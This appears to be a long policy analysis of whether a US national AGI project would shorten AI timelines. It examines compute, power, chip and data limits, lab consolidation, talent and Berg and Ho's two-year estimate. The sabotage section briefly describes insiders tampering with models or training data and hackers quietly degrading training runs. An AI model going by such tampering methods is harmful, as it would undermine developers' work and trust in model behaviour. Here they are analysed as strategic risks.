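Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, mainly because he didn't think a start-up could protect AGI from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. He thought the project would build its cluster at record speed, but he did not estimate how much time it would save. He considered AGI plausible by 2027, about when the project would begin, so on his dates the project could hardly speed up AGI itself and could shorten only the time between AGI and more powerful systems.

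### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

To shorten timelines, a state project has to scale up AI training faster than companies would without it. Epoch AI estimated in August 2024 that the largest training runs used about 5×10²⁵ FLOP and would reach about 2×10²⁹ by 2030 if they kept growing fourfold a year. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, which took about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, a 2019 model that could write only rudimentary text.

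Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size would probably be feasible, but did not predict that anyone would pay for it. The run could, for example, use the equivalent of 30 million H100s for three months at 40% of full speed. The hardware would cost around $200 billion, the amount Carey had treated as the most a government could spend.

Epoch AI reached this conclusion by looking at four things that might run short. For each, it estimated how much one developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a training run that would allow, assuming the run lasted two to nine months. The ranges below are 80% intervals.

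| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power, at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Power, across many sites | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ FLOP |
| Data | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² FLOP |
| Latency | 3×10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP |

Epoch AI thought power would probably be the first limit to bind. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed about 27 megawatts, because each of its 16,000 H100s drew 1,700 watts once cooling and other equipment were included. A run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much computation but only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that gain, and training to take three times as long. All US data centres together were using a little over 20 gigawatts on average.

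Few sites could supply that much. Companies were discussing campuses of up to 5 gigawatts, so Epoch AI also considered training one model across many data centres. It expected US data-centre capacity to grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 going to other uses and 30 to AI. The best-equipped company might be able to use a quarter of that 30, about 8 gigawatts, for one run.

This estimate assumes that the power supply grows no faster than utilities and analysts were predicting. Their forecasts were cautious mainly because permits, transmission lines and grid connections were hard to get, and Epoch AI thought political support could ease some of these problems. Cost was a smaller obstacle. Even if developers had to pay for new gas plants and their fuel, power would add only about 20% to the cost of their chips, rising to 40% by 2030 as chips became cheaper. Companies could not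 simply outbid other customers, because regulators scrutinise the prices that utilities charge. But a developer that planned three to five years ahead and paid for new power stations could get much more power than the forecasts allowed.

A training run on the forecast scale would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one laboratory could get a fifth of the world's supply, manufacturers would have to produce about 100 million. Nvidia expected to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, had plenty of capacity for the processors themselves, since 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of its production at the relevant level of technology. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory and in advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one chip.

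Epoch AI expected production of AI chips to grow by 30% to 100% a year. Under its middle estimate, there would be enough chips for a training run of 9×10²⁹ FLOP, even after setting aside those used by rival laboratories and paying users. In an extreme case, where TSMC devoted all its most advanced production to AI chips from 2024 to 2030, the run could be about ten times larger if packaging and memory kept up. A government that redirected chip production could hardly gain more than that, and makers of phones and computers would lose access to TSMC's most advanced production.

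**Data.** The indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read, or about 30 times as many as the largest known training sets. By a common rule of thumb, a model should have one parameter (an adjustable number inside it) for every 20 tokens of training data, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The whole web would therefore suit a model with 25 trillion parameters:

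6 × (25 × 10¹²) × (500 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is less than half of the forecast run. Images, video and audio might triple the data, allowing runs about ten times larger. Models could also generate their own training data, but this would roughly double the compute needed. Data was the most uncertain of the four limits, with a range of more than three orders of magnitude.

**Latency.** A model trains in steps, and each step has to finish before the next can use its results. Adding chips lets a developer process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point the extra data helps little, and signals still take time to travel between chips. More money would not get a state project past this limit without different network designs or training methods. But the limit was at least 15 times larger than the forecast run. Even if the data centres sat on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre,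 signal delays would still allow 240 million updates in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6×10³¹ FLOP.

The ranges give a rough idea of how much a state project could have added. The middle estimate for chips would support a run 4.5 times the size of the forecast one, equal to 13 months of progress if training runs grow fourfold a year. The top of the power range is ten times the forecast, or 20 months of progress. To gain more than that by 2030, a project would have had to increase the supply of chips and power beyond what Epoch AI thought likely. But both ranges also extend below 2×10²⁹, so without help, companies might have fallen behind the trend. In that case, a government could have saved time just by getting power stations and transmission lines built, and its main contribution would have been to prevent a slowdown.

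Growth since 2024 has stayed fairly close to the forecast. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. In 2024 Epoch AI had estimated that spending on training runs was growing about 2.5-fold a year. But the largest known training run, Grok 4's, is less than half the size that fourfold annual growth since mid-2024 would imply for the end of 2026, about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP. Companies may not have disclosed larger runs.

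Epoch AI also made one of the few attempts to put a price on getting advanced AI earlier. Its simple model assumes that full automation will make consumption practically unlimited and that people value next year's consumption 2% less than this year's. Under these assumptions, a typical person would give up 26% of their consumption every year until automation arrived to have it in 20 years instead of 30. For the United States, that would be about $4.7 trillion a year, far more than the cost of any megaproject. Epoch AI described its assumptions as aggressive, and the one about unlimited consumption matters most. The model also leaves out the chance that earlier automation makes things go badly, which would reduce the value of acceleration and might make it negative.

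### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024, three months after Epoch AI's study, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress. Its top recommendation was that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", but added that they would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The second part goes well beyond the usual meaning of AGI, so a programme could reach human-level AI and still fall short of the Commission's goal. Over the following months, as Berg and Ho note, the Energy Department also repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project and indicated that it would use its powers to help such a project.

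The Commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multi-year contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Companies could then plan around government orders well before they needed the money, which matters when a power station or a chip-packaging plant takes years to build. The Commission also asked for the defence secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority under the rules that let defence orders go ahead of other customers' orders. This would serve a similar purpose to the Manhattan Project's AAA rating.

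These measures would help with only some of the obstacles Epoch AI described. Contracts could pay for chips and power plants, and a priority rating could move an AI project to the front of the queue for scarce equipment, but neither would remove the need for transmission line permits. The Commission did not ask Congress to merge the laboratories or pool their chips, so a programme that followed its wording would not get the fourfold to fivefold jump in compute that Berg and Ho expect from consolidation. Its gains would have to come from extra money and priority over other buyers.

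The recommendation included no budget or target date. The Commission also did not estimate how much sooner its programme would reach AGI than the companies it proposed to fund.

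## Winter 2024 to 2025: would one merged project be faster than several laboratories?

The Commission proposed to fund AI companies without merging them. Aschenbrenner had expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site and work for one government project. Such a project would have more chips than any single company, but chips speed up progress only if researchers find good uses for them. Over the winter of 2024–25, analysts disagreed about whether a merger would make researchers work faster or slower.

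### What a merger could save

Laboratories keep their best methods secret, so each has to rediscover much of what its rivals already know. Researchers in China call this knowledge a model's "recipe", according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. A recipe covers the size of the model, the mix of training data and many small, unwritten tricks.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. Laboratory researchers told Harris and Harris that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. Anson Ho estimates that the field takes about a year to make a tenfold gain. Sharing insights freely could therefore bring a lagging team forward by many months. The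 leading team would gain less because it already knows most of the best methods, and AGI timelines depend mostly on the leader.

A merger could also end duplicated experiments. Suppose four equal laboratories each spend half their experimental computing on tests that all four run, and half on tests of their own. Together they complete 2.5 laboratories' worth of distinct experiments. A merged project with all their chips and no repeats would complete four laboratories' worth, or 1.6 times as many. Researchers would probably learn less from the extra experiments, because they try the most promising ideas first.

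Both savings are smaller than they look, because methods already spread between companies. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026), and the median researcher at Anthropic had been there for only 0.8 years. Some candidates reveal their team's methods to a rival during job interviews, and some companies publish theirs. Harris and Harris calculate that three techniques released by the Chinese company DeepSeek together raised its computing efficiency more than tenfold. Rival companies also test ideas that the leaders of a merged project might drop.

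### A small pool of researchers

Nobody publishes a count of the people who do frontier research, and company headcounts overstate it. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to AI Scroll's *OpenAI Doubles Down*, which cites the Financial Times. Epoch AI's *AI companies* notes that many of them work in support roles. Epoch AI also found that sales and related work made up 28% of job openings at OpenAI and 31% at Anthropic. Far fewer people could lead a large training run. A recruiter quoted by 华尔街见闻 estimated that there were about 200 in all of China.

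Many frontier researchers in the United States come from abroad. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) samples 675 authors from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Mapping the Institutional Pipeline for Global AI Talent* (Fry and Glennon, 2025) follows 1,757 people with AI doctorates from top US universities. The table also includes a laboratory researcher's estimate and the first hires at Meta's superintelligence lab, which appear in *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (The Star, 2025).

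| Group | Share from abroad | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at NeurIPS 2019 who worked at US institutions | 69% took their first degree outside the US | Sheehan and Zhuang |
| AI doctoral graduates of top US programmes | Over half took their first degree outside the US | Fry and Glennon |
| Researchers at one leading US laboratory | "Well over 50%" foreign-born, by a senior colleague's estimate | Harris and Harris |
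| First 11 researchers named to Meta's lab | All immigrants, seven of them born in China | The Star |

The United States' share of this group is also shrinking. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports a Carnegie China study in which the share of top AI researchers working in the United States fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's share rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. Anthropic listed US immigration policy as a risk to its recruiting when it filed to go public, according to *Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

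Merging laboratories would not add any researchers to this pool. A government could try to enlarge it with higher pay, but training a researcher takes years, so in the short run it would mostly hire people away from other employers.

### Does public money buy research or higher pay?

*Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) found that much of the US government's research money went into higher pay, because most research spending at the time was salaries and the number of scientists hardly responded to pay. If a 1% rise in pay attracts only 0.5% more researchers, a government that raises total spending on researchers by 10% will raise pay by about 6.6% and the number of researchers by only about 3.2%.

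Using US wage survey data, Goolsbee found that government research spending substantially raised the pay of defence-related scientists, such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Mining and civil engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, did not get the same increases, according to *rerouting the pork barrel*, a commentary on the paper. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. On that basis, a programme that seemed to produce $1 billion worth of research produced about $670 million to $770 million worth. Companies without government money also had to match the higher pay, which made their research more expensive, so they did less of it.

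The scarcity Goolsbee described is even more obvious in AI. At large Chinese companies, an ordinary researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (nearly $300,000), twice as much as a year earlier, and a few people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers in the United States signing bonuses of up to $100 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making such offers, but a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus that large.

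But salaries are a small part of what AI companies spend. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, according to 宁明亮. If a government paid 1,000 researchers $10 million each, that would cost $10 billion, less than 1.5% as much. So higher pay could take up only a little of a state project's budget. The project would be more likely to waste money bidding up the price of chips, which are also in short supply.

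If a state project hired 300 leading researchers, private laboratories would lose 300 people whom they could not quickly replace. This loss would be a bigger problem than the wage bill, which would be small compared with the cost of chips. A full merger would avoid this competition for staff by employing both groups of researchers. It would also remove much of the reason for such high salaries, which companies pay partly to keep researchers from joining rivals. But cutting salaries would give researchers a reason to leave.

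AI agents could ease the limit on staff, because a project can add agents by buying more computing time. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently been doubling about every month. Leading researchers' pay would probably have started to fall if agents were already replacing them, but it is still rising, which suggests that agents have so far made the best people more valuable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers expect this to change and want to earn as much as they can first. If they are right, Goolsbee's finding will matter less for AI, and chips will limit research more than staff will.

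### What would slow a merged project

Harris and Harris take the idea of a national project seriously and expect its security rules to slow research. Staff would face questions about their relatives and past travel, constant monitoring of their communications, and inspections of their phones and laptops. Security officials told them that the ordinary Top Secret clearance process is too slow, so a new project would need its own. They also recommend building far from cities to make it harder for foreign spies to listen in. Some researchers would refuse to leave San Francisco for a remote site under surveillance, though Harris and Harris suspect that many of the best would go because they see their work as a calling.

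Secrecy would also remove some of the benefit of merging. Security agencies usually limit each person to the information their job requires, which prevents the short, casual conversations that spread good methods. Groves imposed this rule on the Manhattan Project, though Oppenheimer won more open discussion among the scientists at Los Alamos. Harris and Harris hope better tools could reduce the disruption to daily work, and think companies could have prototypes of them within a year.

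The largest risk is losing foreign staff. A project that accepted only people with a first degree from an American university would have excluded more than two-thirds of the US-based researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample. Harris and Harris want to expand an existing scheme that lets foreign experts work at US national laboratories. The Manhattan Project relied on émigrés such as Enrico Fermi and Hans Bethe, but another émigré, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb.

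Researchers shut out of the project might take their skills abroad. So far, few have left. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025 and ten were working in China. But even a few departures can matter. One of the ten, Yang Zhilin, founded Moonshot AI, whose Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

Many American researchers might leave as well. According to Axios, top researchers care about access to computing power, influence over what their company builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach. A merged project could offer plenty of computing power, but anyone who disagreed with its leaders would have no rival US laboratory to join. Frequent departures interrupt projects and unsettle the people who stay.

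Government purchasing could add further months of delay. Federal agencies normally have to invite competing bids, and a losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office, which has up to 100 days to decide. Officials can override some of these delays in an emergency, as they did in the 1940s.

These delays matter because the gain from pooling chips is modest. Berg and Ho's fourfold to fivefold increase in compute would save only about five months if methods kept improving tenfold a year with or without a merger. If secrecy and resignations cut that improvement to fivefold a year, a merged project that started with 4.5 times the compute would lose its whole advantage after 26 months. Merging would then still bring AGI sooner if it were a year away, but would delay it if it were four years away. Nobody has measured how much a merger would slow research, so the example shows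 only that merging could plausibly either speed up or delay AGI.

### Forethought's analysis

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, is the most careful attempt to weigh these effects. It examines how merging several Western projects into one would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. Forethought published it in December, two weeks after the Commission's report, and called it a rough note with conclusions it had limited confidence in.

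A merged project would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's systems and show that their own are safe.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooled chips could speed up American development and widen its lead, and a country with a larger lead can afford to slow down later. But Forethought lists several reasons why this might not happen:

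- China might merge its own laboratories in response, perhaps more efficiently than the United States.
- The American project would probably have more bureaucracy and fewer new ideas than several competing companies.
- China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips.
- A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to slow down, even with a large lead.

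Forethought did not estimate the size of any of these effects, so it could not say whether a merger would speed up US AI development.

A single project would have fewer systems to defend and better access to government protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would probably attack it sooner and with more effort. Weak points such as employees and buildings multiply as an organisation grows, so a merged project much larger than the separate companies combined could be easier to penetrate. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and would have a stronger motive. It also sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies.

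A merged project would concentrate power. No other Western laboratory would have the expertise to expose misconduct, the public would probably get less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the government. Forethought worries that a small group could use such a project to seize power permanently. Laws could require the project to share its models and submit to oversight, but a government can repeal a law more easily than it can remove commercial competitors.

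Forethought's best guess is that a merger would be "probably net bad", mainly because of this concentration of power. It holds this view tentatively because the effects on racing and security could go either way and it has not modelled how the risks compare. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do, and someone who put it higher might favour a merger. Forethought would also reconsider if the government could not secure several companies, if China could not speed up much in response, or if somebody designed convincing limits on a single project. It thinks the quality of the arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

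Forethought's main objection to a merger is about power, so even clear proof that merging would speed up AI would not settle the question for it. It also suggests a compromise in which a central project would do only pretraining and safety testing, then share models close to the best available with private companies, which would refine and sell them. This would keep some competition at the later stages of training, where, by Kaplan's figures, recent Claude models have made much of their progress. The compromise might slow AI development less than a full merger, but companies would depend on the central project for every new base model.

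### Delay through sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a national project to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would provoke attacks. They think no major power would wait for a rival to build it, because success could leave other countries powerless and failure could endanger everyone. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

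Attackers could steal information, then bribe or threaten insiders to tamper with a model or its training data. Hackers could quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed worse than its developers expected. They could also attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and a government could use missiles as a last resort. Training runs sometimes go wrong without sabotage, so engineers might spend months looking for a technical fault before suspecting an attack. Losing one 100-day run would cancel about two-thirds of the five months that pooling chips might save.

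Protecting the data centres could delay the project even more. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that companies cannot defend buildings above ground against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that putting a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction, adding several years, and would make later expansion very difficult. They give no source for that estimate. If it is even roughly right, a project that waited for an underground data centre would lose far more time than it gained by merging.

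Other researchers doubt that the threat of sabotage would last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a well-funded state project could have very strong security and use many AI agents to fix software flaws. Once cyberattacks stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, which would be dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the threat alone could keep progress slow, but only while countries can see and reach each other's projects. Data centres full of advanced chips make that fairly easy today.

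Private laboratories are exposed to most of the same attacks. Harris and Harris describe a scenario in which Chinese agents steal a company's work as it nears superintelligence and then sabotage what remains. A merger would increase the danger mainly by announcing the goal and gathering the best people and chips in fewer places. Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to be able to tell such projects apart from data centres that serve ordinary customers, and a declared national project would be easy to identify.

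### Is a merger inevitable?

Some people who see these drawbacks still support a well-designed merger because they think the government will take over AGI development anyway. Maxwell Tabarrok, an economics writer, answered Aschenbrenner's version of this argument in July 2024. He accepted that investment would grow enormously, that it would produce AGI and that AGI would be essential to military power. He replied that electricity, steel, computing and the internet also became essential to military power, yet the US government mostly remained a customer. To protect a bomber, the government guards the engineers and blueprints for the last few steps of production, not the power stations that supply the factory. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controls nearly the whole process of making them.

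Tabarrok thought AI models were more like electricity. An AI model needs other software, and information about the user's work, to do most jobs. GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems in a test of real software engineering, while Devin, a coding product built around a language model, solved 14% to 23%. An army could therefore buy models from companies and keep its own tools and plans secret.

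This comparison is weaker if the model becomes the valuable secret. A foreign government that steals plans for a power station still has to build one, but a copied model is ready to run on any suitable chips. Newer models can also do far more than GPT-4 could with little extra software. Both points give officials a reason to guard the laboratories closely, though they could do that by setting security standards for private companies.

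Forethought also rejects the claim that a merger is inevitable. Rising training costs favour fewer projects, but a second company can still make a profit if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. The government can also pursue its security interests through defence contracts and partnerships, without a single project. Forethought takes more seriously the risk that one company automates AI research and leaves everyone else behind. One remedy it suggests is to make the leader sell rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If effective compute grows 40-fold a year, from fourfold growth in training compute and Ho's tenfold improvement in methods, buyers would be only seven or eight months behind.

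## July 2025: Epoch AI's estimate of a two-year acceleration

In July 2025, Berg and Ho calculated that a US national project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about two years before companies would reach that size on their own. The run would use 500 times the compute of xAI's Grok 3, the largest model at the time. Forethought's analysis, published seven months earlier, had left open how large the largest training run could be.

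The two-year acceleration applies to the scale of training, not necessarily to the arrival of AGI. Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a national project. They assume it would have enough money and political support that only physical constraints, such as chips and power, could limit it. They calculate the size of the training run twice, first from a budget and then from Nvidia's expected sales.

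### From a budget to a training run

Suppose the project spends Apollo's peak share of GDP, $244 billion, in each of three years. Berg and Ho's hardware price works out at about $45,000 for an H100 in the first year, and they expect a dollar to buy 30% more computing speed in each year after that. The calculation goes like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Three years at $244 billion | $732 billion |
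| The 80% that goes on hardware | $586 billion |
| Value at first-year prices, since later chips are better | $779 billion |
| Computing speed, at 2.2×10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar | 1.7×10²² FLOP per second (17 million H100s) |
| Work done in 100 days at full speed | 1.5×10²⁹ FLOP |
| Work done at 40% of full speed | 5.9×10²⁸ FLOP |
| Doubling for 8-bit arithmetic | 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP |

The final doubling comes from switching from 16-bit numbers to less precise 8-bit ones, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. Developers may not get the full benefit. According to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI, most recent models were still trained in 16-bit, and lower precision could make training less effective. Without any of this speedup, the run would shrink to 5.9×10²⁸ FLOP. This would affect the acceleration less than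 the halving suggests, because the forecast for companies in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* also assumes 8-bit training.

Three years from July 2025 would end in mid-2028, so a run can finish in 2027 only if the three budgets are those of 2025, 2026 and 2027. A 100-day run that ends on 31 December has to start by 22 September, with every chip installed and working. Because chips improve, the third year's purchases supply 42% of the computing power. If they arrived too late, the run would use about 7×10²⁸ FLOP, which would reduce the acceleration by five months if training compute grows fourfold a year. A budget at the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, $122 billion a year, would halve the run's computing power and reduce the acceleration by six months.

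### From chip sales to a training run

The second calculation is based on Nvidia's expected sales. Berg and Ho multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and allowed for four years of depreciation, which gave $99 billion of AI hardware already in the United States. They then projected US purchases averaging about $230 billion a year. They estimated that the existing and projected hardware would together amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents, and that a 100-day run on all of it would come to around 3×10²⁹ FLOP.

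With the assumptions of the first calculation, the answer is smaller:

(27 × 10⁶ chips) × (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) × 0.4 = 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP

To reach 3×10²⁹, the chips would have to run at 64% of full speed or train for 160 days. EPRI says large training runs typically achieve 30–40%. Berg and Ho do not explain the difference, but their headline figure of 2×10²⁹ matches the calculation above.

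| Figure in the post | What it describes | Inputs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP | The run that an Apollo-sized budget could buy | 17 million H100-equivalents, 100 days, 40% of full speed |
| 2×10²⁹ FLOP | The headline estimate for the end of 2027 | 27 million H100-equivalents, 100 days, 40% of full speed |
| 3×10²⁹ FLOP | The run from projected chip sales | 27 million H100-equivalents, and either 64% of full speed or 160 days |

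Other figures in the post are also imprecise. It describes 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP as about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, but the ratio is about 5,700. Only the headline figure is close to 10,000 times GPT-4's compute. The post also gives Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 as 3×10²⁹ FLOP, while the original study's main figure was 2×10²⁹. The figure of 27 million chips is also hard to reproduce. At the prices in the first calculation, the existing hardware plus three years of purchases at $230 billion a year would come to 18 to 22 million chips. The range depends on whether the $230 billion includes costs other than hardware. Berg and Ho may have expected sales to rise, so that more of the money would go to later and better chips.

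None of this changes the conclusion much. The largest of the three figures is 2.5 times the smallest, a difference of eight months at fourfold annual growth. Leaving out Google's own chips, which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024, errs in the other direction, since including them would enlarge the pool by a third and add two or three months.

The similarity of the two budgets matters more. Berg and Ho find it reassuring that $244 billion a year is in line with projected sales, because factories could then probably supply the chips. But it also means US companies were going to buy about that many chips anyway. On the second calculation, the government's spending would therefore only displace private purchases. Even if Nvidia could fill both sets of orders, giving the project 44 million H100-equivalents instead of 27 million, the project would gain only four months.

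### Where the two years come from

The acceleration depends on when companies would have completed a run of the same size. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put the largest runs at 5×10²⁵ FLOP as of August 2024. At fourfold annual growth, the largest run would have been about 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Grok 3 took about 4×10²⁶, which put the industry a year ahead of that trend. The table shows how long after the end of 2027 companies would match the project, depending on where the trend starts and how fast it grows.

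| Size of the project's run | From August 2024, at 4× a year | From Grok 3, at 4× a year | From Grok 3, at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| 2×10²⁹ FLOP | 2.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.0 year |
| 3×10²⁹ FLOP | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |

Two years is therefore a fair estimate based on the 2024 forecast, but somewhat high compared with the models that existed when Berg and Ho wrote. EPRI estimates that growth since 2018 has been 4.2-fold a year, which supports the middle column.

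Companies' building plans provide another check on the two-year estimate. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs each month by the end of 2027. Over 100 days, that is about 1.6×10²⁸ FLOP. A state run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would be 13 times larger, a lead of 1.8 years if training compute grows fourfold each year. This assumes Microsoft uses the whole site for a single run, so the real lead could be longer.

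Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 also assumed much longer training than the 100 days in Berg and Ho's project. If the project ran its chips for nine months instead, it would do 2.7 times as much computation. Training compute that grows fourfold a year takes almost nine months to increase that much, but the project would finish nearly six months later, so the net gain would be about three months.

Berg and Ho's smaller claim, that consolidation alone would gain about a year, depends on an assumption they make in a footnote. A company uses only some of its chips for its largest training run, and they assume that a merged project would use the same fraction, so its largest run would grow by the same factor as the pool of chips, four to five times.

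The rest of the two years comes from the project using all of its chips for the training run. A company two years behind the project would be doing a run of about 1.25×10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027, which takes 1.8 million H100-equivalents for 100 days. If the project's 27 million H100-equivalents are 4.5 times what the leading company has, that company has 6 million and is using 30% of them for the run. Using 100% instead of 30% gives the project another factor of 3.3, or ten months, on top of the 13 months from pooling.

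Those ten months are the less convincing part of the estimate. Companies hold back 70% of their chips because they need them for other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research in 2025, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A project that put every chip into one run would have to shut down most commercial AI services in the United States for more than three months, and its researchers would have no chips for experiments. Keeping half the chips for other work would reduce the gain by six months. Besides, a company that thought one enormous run worthwhile could stop its other work without help from the state.

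The pooling figure holds up fairly well against later data. By Epoch AI's middle estimates for the end of 2025, the five leading American developers had the following:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

Together they had 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. Pooling them would gain about 11 months at fourfold annual growth. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. A government could also take chips that these laboratories don't use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that the five largest US cloud companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. That would be about 14 million H100-equivalents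 at the end of 2025, half of what Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027. It is eight times what OpenAI was using and would gain 18 months. Much of it is abroad or in use for other work, so four to five times OpenAI's compute is a reasonable middle figure.

### The power calculation

Berg and Ho next asked whether one site could supply electricity for 27 million H100-equivalents. They put the requirement at 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts, and list these inputs:

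- A server with eight H100s needs 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip.
- Cooling and other equipment in the building add 10%.
- New chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.
- The chips work at 40% of full speed.

If all the chips were H100s, they would need 27 million × 1,275 watts × 1.1, or about 38 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power for the same work. The requirement halves to about 19 gigawatts if the project buys its computing power in the same proportions as in the first calculation, and if chips from 2025, 2026 and 2027 are 1.4, 1.96 and 2.74 times as efficient as an H100. Multiplying by 0.4 gives 7.6 gigawatts, close to the published figure. Without that multiplication, Berg and Ho's number would be 18.5 gigawatts.

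The multiplication assumes that a chip running at 40% of full speed draws 40% of full power. But the 40% is the share of its theoretical maximum operations that a chip performs. A chip waiting for data performs few operations and still draws a good deal of power, as do the memory, fans and network equipment around it.

*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power drawn by a server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory while it trained a language model with 13 billion parameters. The server drew a median of 7.9 kilowatts and a maximum of 8.4, compared with 1.9 when idle. Under Berg and Ho's assumption, it would have drawn 4.1 kilowatts. It drew 4.7 kilowatts even while training a small image classifier that kept its chips only 36% busy.

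A single server may not represent a large cluster, where chips also spend time waiting for other servers. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) therefore combined the Brookhaven measurements with published data from training runs across several servers. Even the most demanding work averaged no more than 76% of rated power. A paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, written a month after Berg and Ho's, cites an estimate of about 70% and adds that making chips work faster would have little or no effect on peak demand. The 0.4 is therefore inconsistent with a paper that Epoch AI co-authored.

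xAI's first Colossus data centre shows the size of the error. It had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, or 1,500 watts per chip. Berg and Ho's method would predict 56 megawatts.

| Assumption about power draw | Requirement for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 40% of the rating (Berg and Ho) | 7.4 gigawatts |
| 76% of the rating, the highest average that Newkirk and colleagues found | 14 gigawatts |
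| 83% of the rating, the peak in Brookhaven's stress test | 15 gigawatts |
| The full rating | 18.5 gigawatts |

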